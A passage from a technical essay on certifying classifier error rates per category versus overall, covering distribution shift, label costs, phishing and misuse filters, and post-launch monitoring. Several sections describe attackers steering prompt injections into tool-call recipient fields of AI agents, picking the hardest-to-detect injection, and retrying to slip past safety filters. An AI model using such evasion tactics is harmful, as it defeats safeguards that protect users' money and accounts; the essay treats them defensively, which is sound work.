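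The proof compares two situations that produce the same unlabelled data, and it also applies to the message filter. Suppose 1 percent of new messages are fraud of a familiar kind, and another 3 percent look like invoices and get low fraud scores. That 3 percent could be real invoices in one situation and a new kind of fraud in the other. Because the messages are identical, any method that has only the messages must treat both situations the same way.

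Now require an error rate of at most 10 percent on fraud. If the 3 percent are fraud, they make up three quarters of all fraud, so the filter may let through at most 0.10/0.75 of them, or 13 percent. Out of 10,000 messages, 300 are of this kind, and the filter must defer at least 260 of them or label them fraud. If they are genuine invoices, it has to do the same to them for no benefit. In general, when the doubtful messages have share $m$ and would make up a fraction $\theta$ of the category, the filter must treat at least

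$$m\,\frac{\theta-\alpha}{\theta}$$

of all inputs in this way. Han and colleagues state the result for prediction sets, where the cost is the same number of unnecessary labels. The theorem rules out a method that guarantees the limit in both situations without paying this cost in the harmless one.

The result depends on the shift being unrestricted. The old per-category thresholds remain valid under a change of mix. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but a given input keeps the same chance of having each label. If most messages like the doubtful ones used to be genuine, most still are. The organisation can then reweight its old examples by how much more common each sort of input has become, provided the old data contain such messages. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes covariate shift and a cap, $B$, on how many times more common any input may become. The overall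 error rate is then at most $B$ times the old one, by the same argument as for a change of mix.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute assumptions like these but cannot confirm them, because the two situations in the proof look identical without labels. A fraudster who copies genuine invoices deliberately breaks the covariate-shift assumption, so the assumption is much easier to defend for a new camera angle than for any task with an adversary.

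### Paying for new labels

The remaining option is to label new inputs. Han and colleagues collect $m$ labelled examples of each of $K$ classes after the shift and set each class's threshold with the exact binomial calculation. They include a class in every prediction set unless

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \frac{\delta}{2K}.$$

With 60 classes, $\alpha$ at 10 percent and $\delta$ at 5 percent, this takes 74 examples per class, or 4,440 in all. The formula is the usual one for a joint claim, except for the 2, which appears because half of $\delta$ is reserved for a second claim that the thresholds are not much stricter than necessary.

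Just above the minimum, the guarantee is valid but not very useful. On the human-action data with new people, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as the on-average rule gave with the same labels. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels, and Han and colleagues proved that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on that rate.

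The on-average rule needs a fair number of new labels before it is worth using. On the same data, thresholds from old examples did better for the weakest classes until there were about 42 new labels per class. The old thresholds were based on about 334 examples per class, and evidently that much slightly outdated data was more useful than a few dozen current examples.

Under a more severe shift, the new labels help sooner but may not help enough. With 15 labelled sketches per class, 15,000 in total, Sharma and Dutta raised coverage for the worst class from zero to only about 53 percent.

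Recalibrating on new labels also cannot make a worse classifier more accurate. Priye and colleagues turned 5 percent of the confident, correct answers into errors and then recalibrated on new labels. The error rate among accepted requests returned to 8.7 percent, within the 10 percent limit, but the classifiers accepted only 52 percent of requests. When the researchers turned 10 percent of those answers into errors, no threshold qualified in any trial.

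Rare categories increase the number of samples needed, as they did at launch. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues needed 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. When they drew that many at random from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, on average 59 percent of the classes got fewer than 91. For the ten-category filter, each new set of per-category certificates at 2 percent takes about 17,000 random messages, as the first set did. The organisation also has to notice that its inputs have changed before it knows to collect them.

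## When one overall bound is enough and when each category needs its own

Certifying each category separately can take thousands of labels at launch and again after each shift, so an organisation needs a reason to do it. Basu argued that an agent with 10 to 20 intents should usually settle for an overall certificate, because few intents have enough labelled examples for a bound of their own, a proven limit on the overall error rate is better than none, and the operator can watch each intent's errors after launch. Each of these reasons is partly right.

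### Basu's argument

Examples are scarce, even though the exact bound needs far fewer than the 120 per intent that Basu asked for. But a lack of evidence about an intent is a poor reason to let the classifier act on it. The operator can send that intent's queries to the large model instead. Basu's plan for new deployments does this for the deployment as a whole. It sends every query to the large model until about 120 verified examples have accumulated, and then the agent starts to serve cached answers. Applying the same rule to each intent would keep sending queries for rare intents to the large model until those intents had enough examples of their own.

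A compressed model can still handle most decisions even if it must pass every decision in one category to the full model. In the clinical study by Lazem and Teahan, three of the eleven compressed models had to pass on every "reject" decision, yet each of the eleven handled between 80 and 99 percent of decisions.

The claim that an overall certificate is better than none has stronger support, mostly from research on semantic caches. A semantic cache stores a language model's past answers and reuses one when a new query is similar enough to an old one. One such system, vCache, limits the chance of a wrong reply to each query by learning a separate rule for each stored answer. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache made only 12 to 55 percent of the errors its limit allowed on three public query streams. It cannot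 reuse a stored answer until that answer has four labels of its own, and between 33 and 64 percent of its decisions involved answers with fewer. Their alternative, Surplus, applies one limit to the whole stream and reuses answers where the estimated risk is lowest. It reused 40 percent more answers than vCache on these streams and stayed within its limit in all 15 combinations of stream and limit tested.

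Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, found an even larger loss of reuse. With a 3 percent error limit on a collection of chat prompts, their copy of vCache reused answers for 3.1 percent of queries and got 0.08 percent of all queries wrong. A single similarity threshold for every stored answer reused 36.1 percent and got 2.7 percent wrong, but without any guarantee. At a 1 percent limit on prompts from the same source, vCache reused answers for 16.4 percent of queries in one of the two studies and 1.2 percent in the other, perhaps because they ordered the queries or filled the cache differently.

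An overall limit should also allow more automation because it never rules out thresholds that separate limits would permit. If every category's error rate is within 2 percent, the overall rate is too. But a stored answer is a much narrower category than an intent, so the cache results are good evidence against splitting a limit thousands of ways, weaker evidence against splitting it 20 ways, and hardly any evidence against giving two or three severe categories their own limits.

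An overall certificate can also do harm if people read more into it than it proves. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a typical example. It describes a low-compute substitute for a compute-intensive test of whether an image classifier's answer survives small changes to the image. The substitute's average rate of wrong approvals matched its limit, but four of the ten classes exceeded that limit. About 12 percent of its approvals for cat and deer images were wrong, so the overall figure would have badly misled someone who relied on an approved picture of a deer.

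Monitoring detects a failure only after it has harmed someone, and an intent that is too rare to certify also produces few errors to count. Monitoring can therefore replace a bound only where a series of errors would do little harm, so Basu's conclusion depends mainly on how much harm the errors do and who suffers it.

### Conditions for relying on the overall bound

An overall bound is enough if all of the following conditions hold. If a condition fails for a particular category, that category needs separate treatment, but the others may not.

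1. *An error costs about the same in every category.* The bound limits the number of errors, which limits the harm only if errors are roughly interchangeable. Basu's own examples are not: a wrong cached answer about the weather is annoying, while a wrong financial transaction can do real harm.

2. *Each affected person meets the whole mix of categories.* Someone whose inputs fall into category $k$ with frequency $q_k$ has an error rate of $\sum_k q_k r_k$, which can be far from $R$ if the $q_k$ differ from the overall shares. Suppose the categories are languages. A person who writes only in a language with 2 percent of the traffic gets that language's error rate every time, and a 2 percent overall limit allows it to be 100 percent.

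3. *The shares stay stable, or the organisation can bound how far they move.* Otherwise the overall rate can exceed its limit although the classifier has got no worse at anything. Cui and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on the first tenth of a stream in which the classes arrived in order. The limit was 1 percent, but by the end between 11.4 and 12.5 percent of all queries had received a wrong answer.

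4. *Nobody can steer inputs into the weakest category.* An average over ordinary traffic is irrelevant to a fraudster who has found the one kind of message that the filter misses.

5. *The bound $\alpha/p_k$ is tolerable for every category that matters.* With two categories of equal size, a 2 percent overall limit allows at most 4 percent in either, which may be acceptable. In Basu's test on the MASSIVE commands, the largest intent made up 30 percent of the calibration data. A 10 percent overall limit allows it an error rate of 33 percent, and the smallest intent, at 6 percent of the data, has no limit at all.

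6. *No law, contract or public statement promises more.* The company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but according to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, independent tests found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) adds that Workado made the claim for all types of text from generative AI programs, which turns it into a claim about every category. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the detector to classify only academic writing effectively. The FTC's final order bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

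7. *Someone can notice the errors and undo them.* If the assistant plays the wrong song, the user stops it, and a cluster of such errors costs little before the operator finds it. A payment to a thief's account may be gone for good.

Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others. A company can meet the sixth by wording its promises carefully, and it can often meet the seventh through the design of its system, for example by delaying payments or by quarantining mail instead of deleting it. But it has much less control over what an attacker sends.

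### When someone can choose the category

For security, the relevant figure is the highest category error rate $r_k$. The overall error rate is an average of the $r_k$ weighted by the shares $p_k$, and an attacker who can choose what to send can change those shares. By sending only inputs from the category where the classifier errs most, the attacker can raise the overall rate to the highest $r_k$, but no higher. The previous section's filter has an overall error rate of about 1.5 percent, but an attacker who targets its one weak category succeeds half the time.

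Even that can be too optimistic, because $r_k$ averages over the category's inputs, and the attacker can choose among those too. Rahman and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried several prompts from attack families absent from the calibration data and used the successful one that was hardest to detect. The error limit for target fields was 2 percent. A fixed threshold modelled on PACT, an existing defence that traces where each field's value came from, left violations in 3.6 to 6.5 percent of target fields. The separate thresholds for each role left none.

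In a harder test, the attacker's value did not appear word for word in the text the filter could read. The fixed threshold left violations in 4.8 percent of target fields on average and 60 percent in the worst case. After recalibration on such attacks, the filter met the separate limits again, but it blocked or changed 84 percent of harmless fields because its score could barely distinguish them from harmful ones. A separate limit for a category protects against new attacks only if somebody collects examples of them, and it does not make a weak detector useful.

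Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 does is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

To keep this below 2 percent, the operator would have to bound $r_k$ at about 0.04 percent, which requires about 7,400 error-free examples of the category at a failure probability of 5 percent. Limiting the number of attempts is probably easier. If the operator closes an account at the first attempt it catches, an attacker with one account succeeds 2 percent of the time, however many attempts the attacker planned.

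### Limiting the average cost

An organisation that knows roughly what its errors cost can limit the average cost instead of the average number. If an error in category $k$ costs $c_k$, the limit becomes

$$\sum_k p_k\, r_k\, c_k \le \eta .$$

Suppose an error in the filter's rarest category does 100 times as much harm as any other error, and the organisation sets $\eta$ at 0.02 ordinary errors per message. In 10,000 messages, the filter may then make 200 ordinary errors or two severe ones. About 100 of the 10,000 messages belong to the rarest category, so that category's error rate cannot exceed 2 percent. Under the plain 2 percent limit, it could have reached 100 percent. The bounds for the other categories do not change.

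One error can now count for 100 units, so to prove the improvement, the on-average rule has to add $100/(n+1)$ to the scaled average instead of $1/(n+1)$. It therefore needs at least 4,999 random messages to meet the limit, the same number needed to protect the rarest category through a plain overall limit.

A cost-weighted limit also still hides a good deal:

- The costs are somebody's judgement. If a severe error is really 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, the same certificate permits ten times the harm that the organisation had in mind.
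- It treats one severe error as equivalent to 100 minor ones, though different people usually suffer them.
- A single cost for wrong payments averages over small and large payments, so a few enormous losses can disappear inside the category.
- The limit depends on the shares, so a change of mix can break it, and an attacker can aim at the category where $r_k c_k$ is highest.

Organisations may also choose weights too weak to protect the severe category, as happened in Rahman and colleagues' tests of reweighting.

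*ReCIRC* (2026) instead aims to spread the risk evenly. It uses separate data to estimate how each input's risk changes with the classifier's setting, then uses those estimates to calibrate one overall limit. The overall guarantee holds however poor the estimates are. If they are accurate, the risk for each kind of input also comes close to the limit. This seems a sensible way to improve an overall certificate, but the estimates are likely to be worst for rare categories, so it does not replace a separate certificate for a category that needs one.

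### Separate bounds for the few severe categories

In most deployments, errors do serious harm in only a few categories. The organisation can certify each of those categories separately and cover the rest with one bound.

Statisticians have worked out a version of this for categories that have an order of severity. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) sorted patients by the severity of their illness, and its first priority was to limit the chance of missing a severe case. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HNPclassifier*, provide software for any number of ordered classes. Number the classes from the most severe, and let $\phi(X)$ be the class that the classifier assigns to input $X$. The method minimises the remaining errors subject to

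$$\mathbb{P}\big(\phi(X) > i \mid Y = i\big) \le \alpha_i \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ except the last,}$$

where each limit holds with a failure probability of $\delta_i$. The left side is the chance that the classifier assigns a true member of class $i$ to a less severe class. Calling a mild case severe doesn't count against these limits.

If fraud is the most severe class in the message filter, the procedure is as follows:

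1. Compute a fraud score for every message, using a model trained on other data.
2. Take a separate set of genuine fraud messages and sort them by score.
3. Set the fraud threshold low enough that few of them fall below it. For a 2 percent limit and a failure probability of 5 percent, the threshold is the lowest score if there are 149 fraud messages, and the thirteenth lowest if there are 1,000.
4. Treat every message at or above the threshold as fraud, and only then sort the others.

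The sample sizes are the same as for the exact binomial bound, because the calculation is the same. The filter does not require a message's true category at run time. It catches more fraud by applying the fraud label more readily, but this also labels more legitimate messages as fraud. A poor fraud score therefore causes many false alarms.

Yang and colleagues' method minimises the remaining errors but does not limit them, so the organisation still needs a bound for them. A joint claim that the error rate is at most 2 percent for fraud and at most 2 percent for the other nine categories pooled takes 183 error-free examples of fraud and 183 of everything else. A joint claim over all ten categories with separate thresholds takes 263 error-free examples of each. Pooling saves the most when the severe categories are not the rarest ones, since it does not make a rare severe category any easier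 to sample.

An operator can also avoid the statistics for severe categories by requiring the user to verify the command. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, which sets rules for makers of smart-home devices, requires a PIN before a voice command can unlock a lock, open a door, garage, gate or window, switch a camera, disarm an alarm or reboot a router. It does not require one for lights.

### Cached voice-assistant commands

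Basu's recommendation is sound for most of what a voice assistant does, if the overall limit is stricter than 10 percent and the severe commands get separate protection. The MASSIVE commands cover the weather, reminders, lights, music, alarms, email, the calendar and general questions. The same person uses several of these every day, notices most mistakes at once and can usually correct them by repeating the command. Nobody gains much by steering a household's requests toward the intent the classifier handles worst.

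The 10 percent limit is too loose to be much use, though, because with the exact bound it lets the classifier answer every command in Basu's test, including the 9 percent it gets wrong. A 5 percent limit reduces the acceptance rate to 83.9 percent, and a 2 percent limit reduces it to 59.1 percent. At one to five cents for each deferred command, the 5 percent limit costs about $2 to $8 per 1,000 commands, and the 2 percent limit about $4 to $20. The operator can weigh that cost against how much wrong answers annoy its users.

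Sending email is harder to reverse than turning on a light, and many assistants also control locks and payments. For these, the harm comes from the action the assistant carries out, not the one the user wanted. If the classifier mistakes "unlock the door" for a command about the lights, the user can try again. Mistaking a command about the lights for "unlock the door" is more dangerous, but the assistant can keep the door from unlocking by mistake if it asks for a PIN or a confirmation first. This check needs no calibration examples because it depends on the assigned intent, which is always available.

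### A misuse filter with one rare, severe category

An overall bound is not enough for a filter that screens chatbot requests for spam, harassment and other misuse if one request in 1,000 asks for help with making a weapon. In 100,000 requests, a 2 percent overall limit allows 2,000 errors, but only 100 of the requests are about weapons, so the filter could miss all of them and still meet the limit. Some errors also do more harm than others, nobody can take back an answer once the user has read it, and people who send weapons requests will look for wording that gets past the filter.

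The severe category needs its own limit, with its threshold set first, as in the fraud example. This will produce many false alarms. If the filter catches 98 of the 100 weapons requests and also flags 1 percent of everything else, reviewers receive about ten harmless requests for every dangerous one. The extra review work is probably worth accepting when the alternative is no limit on the error rate in the category that matters most.

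Collecting the calibration examples is the harder problem. Finding 149 weapons requests would take about 149,000 random requests, so the operator or paid testers will have to write most of them. The certificate then holds for requests like the ones they write. It is useful for comparing versions of the filter and noticing when one is much worse, but it is not a limit on what a determined attacker can achieve. Restricting repeated attempts is at least as important as the certificate.

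### Recipient and account fields in tool calls

An agent that sends email or moves money should have a separate limit for the fields that decide where the email or money goes. An attacker will target these fields, and a transfer to the wrong account is hard to recover. Separate thresholds are easy to apply because the operator knows each field's role before the filter runs, and there is usually enough data. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields per model for calibration, enough for a 1 percent limit under the on-average rule.

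Separate thresholds also worked better when conditions changed. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested on the fourth, for each of six models. Violations in target fields stayed within 2 percent in all 24 cases with separate limits and in 12 of them with an overall limit, although the overall limit was probably looser to begin with. In eight other shifts, role-specific thresholds fixed in advance did as well as calibrated ones. So most of the benefit came from treating the roles separately, and the proof mattered less until there were new labels to recalibrate with.

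Across the six models, the fixed threshold modelled on PACT blocked or changed only 6.6 percent of harmless fields, compared with 30.6 percent for separate limits, and let 2.1 percent of attacks succeed. It may be the better choice for an agent that only drafts messages for its user to check. But it met the 2 percent limit in only 61 percent of shifted conditions on average, which is too unreliable for an agent that makes payments unsupervised. The stricter limit can apply only to recipients, accounts and credentials, while the overall limit covers the body of an email, which outside text may legitimately influence.

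These limits don't make the agent safe as a whole, because they cover only the values in the fields. An agent can satisfy them and still choose the wrong tool, skip a step or leak information in the body of a message.

### A phishing filter that limits blocked legitimate mail

A company that adds a phishing filter may need a guarantee for only one category, legitimate mail. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, built a filter of this kind. A classifier gives each email a suspicion score $s(x)$, and the method compares it with the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of known legitimate emails:

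$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The filter intervenes when $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. With 2,000 legitimate calibration emails and a 1 percent limit, it intervenes when at most 19 of them scored at least as high as the new email. If new legitimate mail is exchangeable with the old, the chance of flagging it is at most $\alpha$, on average over calibration samples. Emails with $p(x)$ above 10 percent go straight through. Those below 10 percent go to an analyst, and those below 1 percent go to a specialist. The filter blocks emails at 0.5 percent or less, but staff can reverse the block. If 98 percent of incoming mail is legitimate, the filter will block at most 49 legitimate emails in every 10,000 incoming emails on average.

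Bista and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 public emails, using a small language model (a fine-tuned BERT) and two general models from 2024 and 2025. They tuned the ordinary threshold in the table on separate validation data to meet the same 1 percent limit.

| Classifier | Legitimate mail flagged, ordinary threshold | Legitimate mail flagged, ConformalGuard | Unwanted mail caught, ordinary threshold | Unwanted mail caught, ConformalGuard |
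|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The guarantee had almost no downside for BERT. In a simulation where 2 percent of mail was phishing, it reduced the number of legitimate emails flagged from 83 to 58 per 10,000, which saves 25 reviews (95 percent interval 10 to 43). GPT-4o did badly because it gave only ten different scores, which left few possible thresholds and forced the use of a very strict one. Averaging three runs at a higher randomness setting gave 105 different scores, and the filter then caught 73.2 percent of unwanted mail while flagging 0.5 percent of legitimate mail. Bista and colleagues would rightly reject the single-run version for this job, since a filter can meet any limit on false alarms by catching nothing.

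If the filter is an extra layer, it makes sense to guarantee the treatment of legitimate mail and not the detection of phishing, even though phishing does more damage. A phishing email that the filter misses leaves the recipient no worse off than without the filter, whereas a blocked invoice is a new harm that the filter causes. The assumptions are also more plausible for legitimate mail. Phishers change their emails to evade the filter, so a bound on missed phishing would soon be out of date, while ordinary senders have no such motive. The reasoning fails if the company removes other defences because of the filter, or tells its staff that whatever reaches the inbox is safe. Then it needs evidence about missed phishing as well, and the detection figures above are too coarse for that. Only 28.7 percent of the unwanted mail was phishing, and the rest was spam. Claude missed 12.5 percent of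 the unwanted mail, and if all of that was phishing, it missed 44 percent of the phishing.

Legitimate mail also varies. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate mail from Enron and tested it on legitimate mail from another collection, it flagged 2.1 percent of the messages, twice the limit. A supplier whose invoices look unusual could have most of them blocked while the average across all legitimate mail stays well under 1 percent. The company can accept this as long as staff check the quarantine and release legitimate mail quickly. Before deleting blocked mail, it should find out which legitimate senders it is blocking.

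## Measuring each category's errors after launch

For intents that were too rare to certify, Basu advised operators to watch the error rates after launch. A deployed classifier doesn't report its own mistakes, so somebody has to work out the right answer for a sample of inputs. Informal monitoring does this without any proven limit on false alarms or missed failures:

1. Draw a sample of recent inputs, including ones that no person has looked at.
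2. Have a person or an AI model label each input without seeing the classifier's answer.
3. Estimate $r_k$ for each category, with an interval around the estimate.
4. Compare the result with a limit chosen in advance.
5. If it is over the limit, check the labels. If they hold up, raise the threshold, defer the category to people or retrain the classifier.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system measures the fraction of views that go to content that breaks a policy, not a classifier's error rate, but the steps are much the same. An AI model typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. If the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount, the system alerts the person on call. The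 team then relabels the same items, and experts check the ones that contributed most to the change before anyone accepts the change as real.

The last step, repairing the classifier after an alarm, also takes labels. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added a small layer to a safety classifier to correct its likely mistakes. After an alarm, they label fresh inputs and refit that layer. They keep the new version only if it performs about as well on other labelled inputs as the old one did before the change. If no version passes within the labelling budget, they retrain the classifier itself. Refitting the layer was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes in which a new kind of harm entered the traffic.

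### Reviewing only what the classifier flagged

The most common fault in the first step is that reviewers check mainly the inputs the classifier flagged, because these usually go to a person anyway. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest filter for low-quality content with this pattern. Staff review everything the filter escalates by default, but they see the items it passes mainly through an audit sample.

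Suppose a misuse filter receives 1,000 harmful requests of one kind in a month. It flags 900 and misses 100, so $r_k$ is 10 percent. Reviewers who check only the flagged requests will find none of the misses, because missed requests are not flagged. If the filter gets worse and misses 300, the reviewers will see 700 flagged requests and still no misses, and they may mistake the drop in flags for a drop in abuse.

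Reviewing flagged inputs shows how many flags are wrong. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million public comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. It removed 57,000 comments, 58 percent of them toxic. A review of the removed comments would show that percentage, but not the roughly 67,000 toxic comments the filter missed. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, although its overall accuracy was close to 95 percent.

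User complaints are a poor substitute for reviewing the rest. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms, in some cases because they went looking for the harmful content. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Retraining the classifier on the same one-sided labels can also damage it. In a stress test, Gao and colleagues retrained their filter mainly on its known errors. When set to pass the lowest-scoring half of the items, the filter missed 72 percent of the low-quality content, compared with 16 percent when it was retrained on a representative sample instead.

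### Sampling the unflagged inputs

The repair is to review some unflagged inputs at random and to record how likely each input was to be chosen. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the operator selects input $i$ for review, and let $S_k$ be the reviewed inputs that truly belong to category $k$. As before, $L_i$ is 1 if the classifier accepted input $i$ and got it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

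$$\hat r_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_k} L_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S_k} 1/\pi_i} .$$

A reviewed input that had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected counts as 50 inputs in the estimate. Gao and colleagues use this weighting for their filter's miss rate. The idea is old in document search, where *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes sampling both retrieved and unretrieved documents.

Suppose the misuse filter flagged 900 harmful requests and left 50,000 requests unflagged, including 100 harmful ones. The operator reviews every flagged request and a random 1,000 of the unflagged ones, so $\pi_i$ is 1 for the first group and 0.02 for the second. On average the sample contains two of the 100 misses. Each is weighted by $1/0.02 = 50$, so the estimated miss rate is $100/(900+100)$, or 10 percent, which is correct. Without the weights it would be $2/902$, or 0.2 percent.

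The estimate is also very uncertain. With two misses in the sample, a 95 percent interval for $r_k$ runs from about 1 to 29 percent. About 13 percent of the time, the sample contains no misses. The estimate is then zero, although the data are still compatible with a rate of 14 percent.

Labelling more inputs helps, but many labels are needed when misses are rare. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the share of toxic comments among the unflagged ones to within 20 percent of its true value. By the standard formula, that requires labelling about 2,200 randomly chosen unflagged comments if the share is 4.1 percent, as it was for their keyword filter, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

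The operator can save labels by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose a second model flags 2,000 of the 50,000 requests as suspicious, and these contain 80 of the 100 misses. The operator reviews 500 of the suspicious requests, each of which counts as 4, and 500 of the other 48,000, each of which counts as 96. With the same 1,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 70 under uniform sampling to 46. Wei and colleagues halved the labelling work in their best case by sampling this way. The second model can be inaccurate without biasing the estimate, since it only affects which requests are sampled more heavily.

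Every input still needs some chance of review. If the operator never samples the 48,000 less suspicious requests, the 20 misses among them cannot appear in the estimate. If the chance is very small, a single error found among those requests gets a large weight, which makes the estimate noisy. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting towards risky items made the interval 46 percent narrower than sampling by views alone, but extreme weighting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. Gao and colleagues cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

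### What small counts can show

If reviewers label 30 inputs from a category and find no errors, the exact 95 percent upper bound on that category's error rate is still 9.5 percent. Reviewers therefore cannot tell from this sample whether the classifier is nearly perfect on the category or wrong on one input in eleven.

Few operators will have even 30 labels a week for a rare category. If the operator of the ten-category filter reviews 1,000 random messages a week, about ten of them come from the smallest category. Even if the filter classifies all ten correctly, its error rate on that category could still be as high as 26 percent. At that rate of review, collecting 149 labels takes about 15 weeks. If the filter starts failing on the category in week 12, the failures will have gone on for a month by then, and the sample will mix the recent errors with labels from 11 good weeks.

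With Pinterest's labelling budget of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Dobi and colleagues can reliably detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5 percent of a policy area's average rate. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many labels.

A clean result can mean that a category is fine or that the sample was too small to reveal a problem, and a dashboard that shows only "no problem found" doesn't distinguish the two. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes this point about checks for unequal error rates among groups of patients. In its simulated data, whether a gap reached statistical significance depended more on its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect than on its size alone. The operator should show the smallest detectable change next to each category's estimate.

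### Errors by the reviewer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that an AI reviewer recognises 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly calls 1 percent of harmless ones harmful. Among the 50,000 unflagged requests, it would find 90 of the 100 real misses and wrongly count about 500 harmless requests as misses. Even if it made no mistakes on the flagged requests, the estimate of $r_k$ would be about 40 percent instead of 10 percent. If the filter missed nothing at all, the estimate would still be about 33 percent. The reviewer's false positives set a floor under the estimate, and the operator cannot detect a change in the real error rate that is small compared with the uncertainty about that floor.

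There is a standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the reviewer calls a fraction $o$ of the inputs harmful, recognises a fraction $s$ of the harmful ones and wrongly accuses a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, the true harmful fraction is

$$\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, $o$ is 1.18 percent and the formula returns the correct 0.2 percent. But the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the operator believes that $f$ is 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected number of misses is negative. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless requests to estimate $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point.

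*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. In one example, the AI reviewer recognises 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of wrong ones. Getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide then takes about 200 human-labelled answers, however many the AI reviewer labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the reviewer is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

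The operator also can't safely measure the reviewer's accuracy once and apply it to every category. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI reviewer to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The reviewer was wrong 2 percent of the time on films and 22 percent on Amazon products. For films, part of the correction for the reviewer's errors relied on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

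Having a person check each apparent miss is often cheaper. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged requests, the AI reviewer would label about 12 harmful, and a person could quickly discard the ten or so that aren't. This doesn't recover the harmful requests that the AI reviewer overlooked. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the classifier, especially if both come from the same base model, and then it won't catch them. People make mistakes too. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three human reviewers was noticeably more accurate than a single reviewer.

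No correction works if the reviewer's findings are not counted. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 conversations, its automated pass-or-fail check reported no failures, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The formula cannot estimate the true rate in this case, because an observed rate of zero is compatible with almost any true rate.

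The AI reviewer noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores. An operator who wants an error rate for each category should first make sure the reviewer's form has a place to record that category's errors.

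### Smoothed estimates

Raw error rates in small categories jump around. With ten labels, a single error moves the estimate from 0 to 10 percent. Many analysts therefore pull each category's estimate towards the average, and pull hardest where there are fewest labels. If category $k$ has $x_k$ errors in $n_k$ labels and the average error rate is $\bar r$, a common formula is

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{x_k + c\,\bar r}{n_k + c}.$$

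This treats the category as if it had $c$ extra labels with the average error rate. Suppose the average is 2 percent and $c$ is 100. A category with one error in ten labels then gets an estimate of 2.7 percent, and one with no errors in ten gets 1.8 percent. If most small categories are close to the average, these estimates are closer to the true error rates than the raw rates of 10 percent and zero.

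The formula fails when one category's error rate differs from the others. With five errors in ten labels, the smoothed estimate is 6.4 percent. If the alarm limit is 10 percent, the alarm will go off only if all ten labels are errors. But a category with a true error rate of 2 percent would produce five or more errors in ten labels less than once in a million samples, so five errors are overwhelming evidence that something is wrong. Analysts usually choose $c$ according to how much the categories have differed in the past, so categories that have long been alike get the strongest smoothing, which delays the alarm when one of them starts to fail.

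Averaging over time has a similar drawback. Dobi and colleagues use a seven-day average for their alerts, which removes much of the daily noise. But if an error rate jumps from 2 to 16 percent overnight, the seven-day average on the first day is only 4 percent.

Smoothed figures help the operator decide which categories should get the next batch of labels. For a category where errors do serious harm, the operator should base the alarm on the raw count.

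### False alarms

Suppose the operator tests each of ten categories every week at the 5 percent level, so that a category with an acceptable error rate has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm. Over a year this gives

$$10 \times 52 \times 0.05 = 26$$

false alarms when nothing is wrong.

With small samples, the number depends on where the limit falls, because error counts are whole numbers. The table assumes 30 labels per category per week and a normal error rate of 2 percent.

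| Errors in 30 labels that set off an alarm | False alarms a year, ten categories | Average weeks to notice a rise to 4% | Average weeks to notice a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 63 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 or more | 11 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 or more | 1.5 | 33 | 2.8 |

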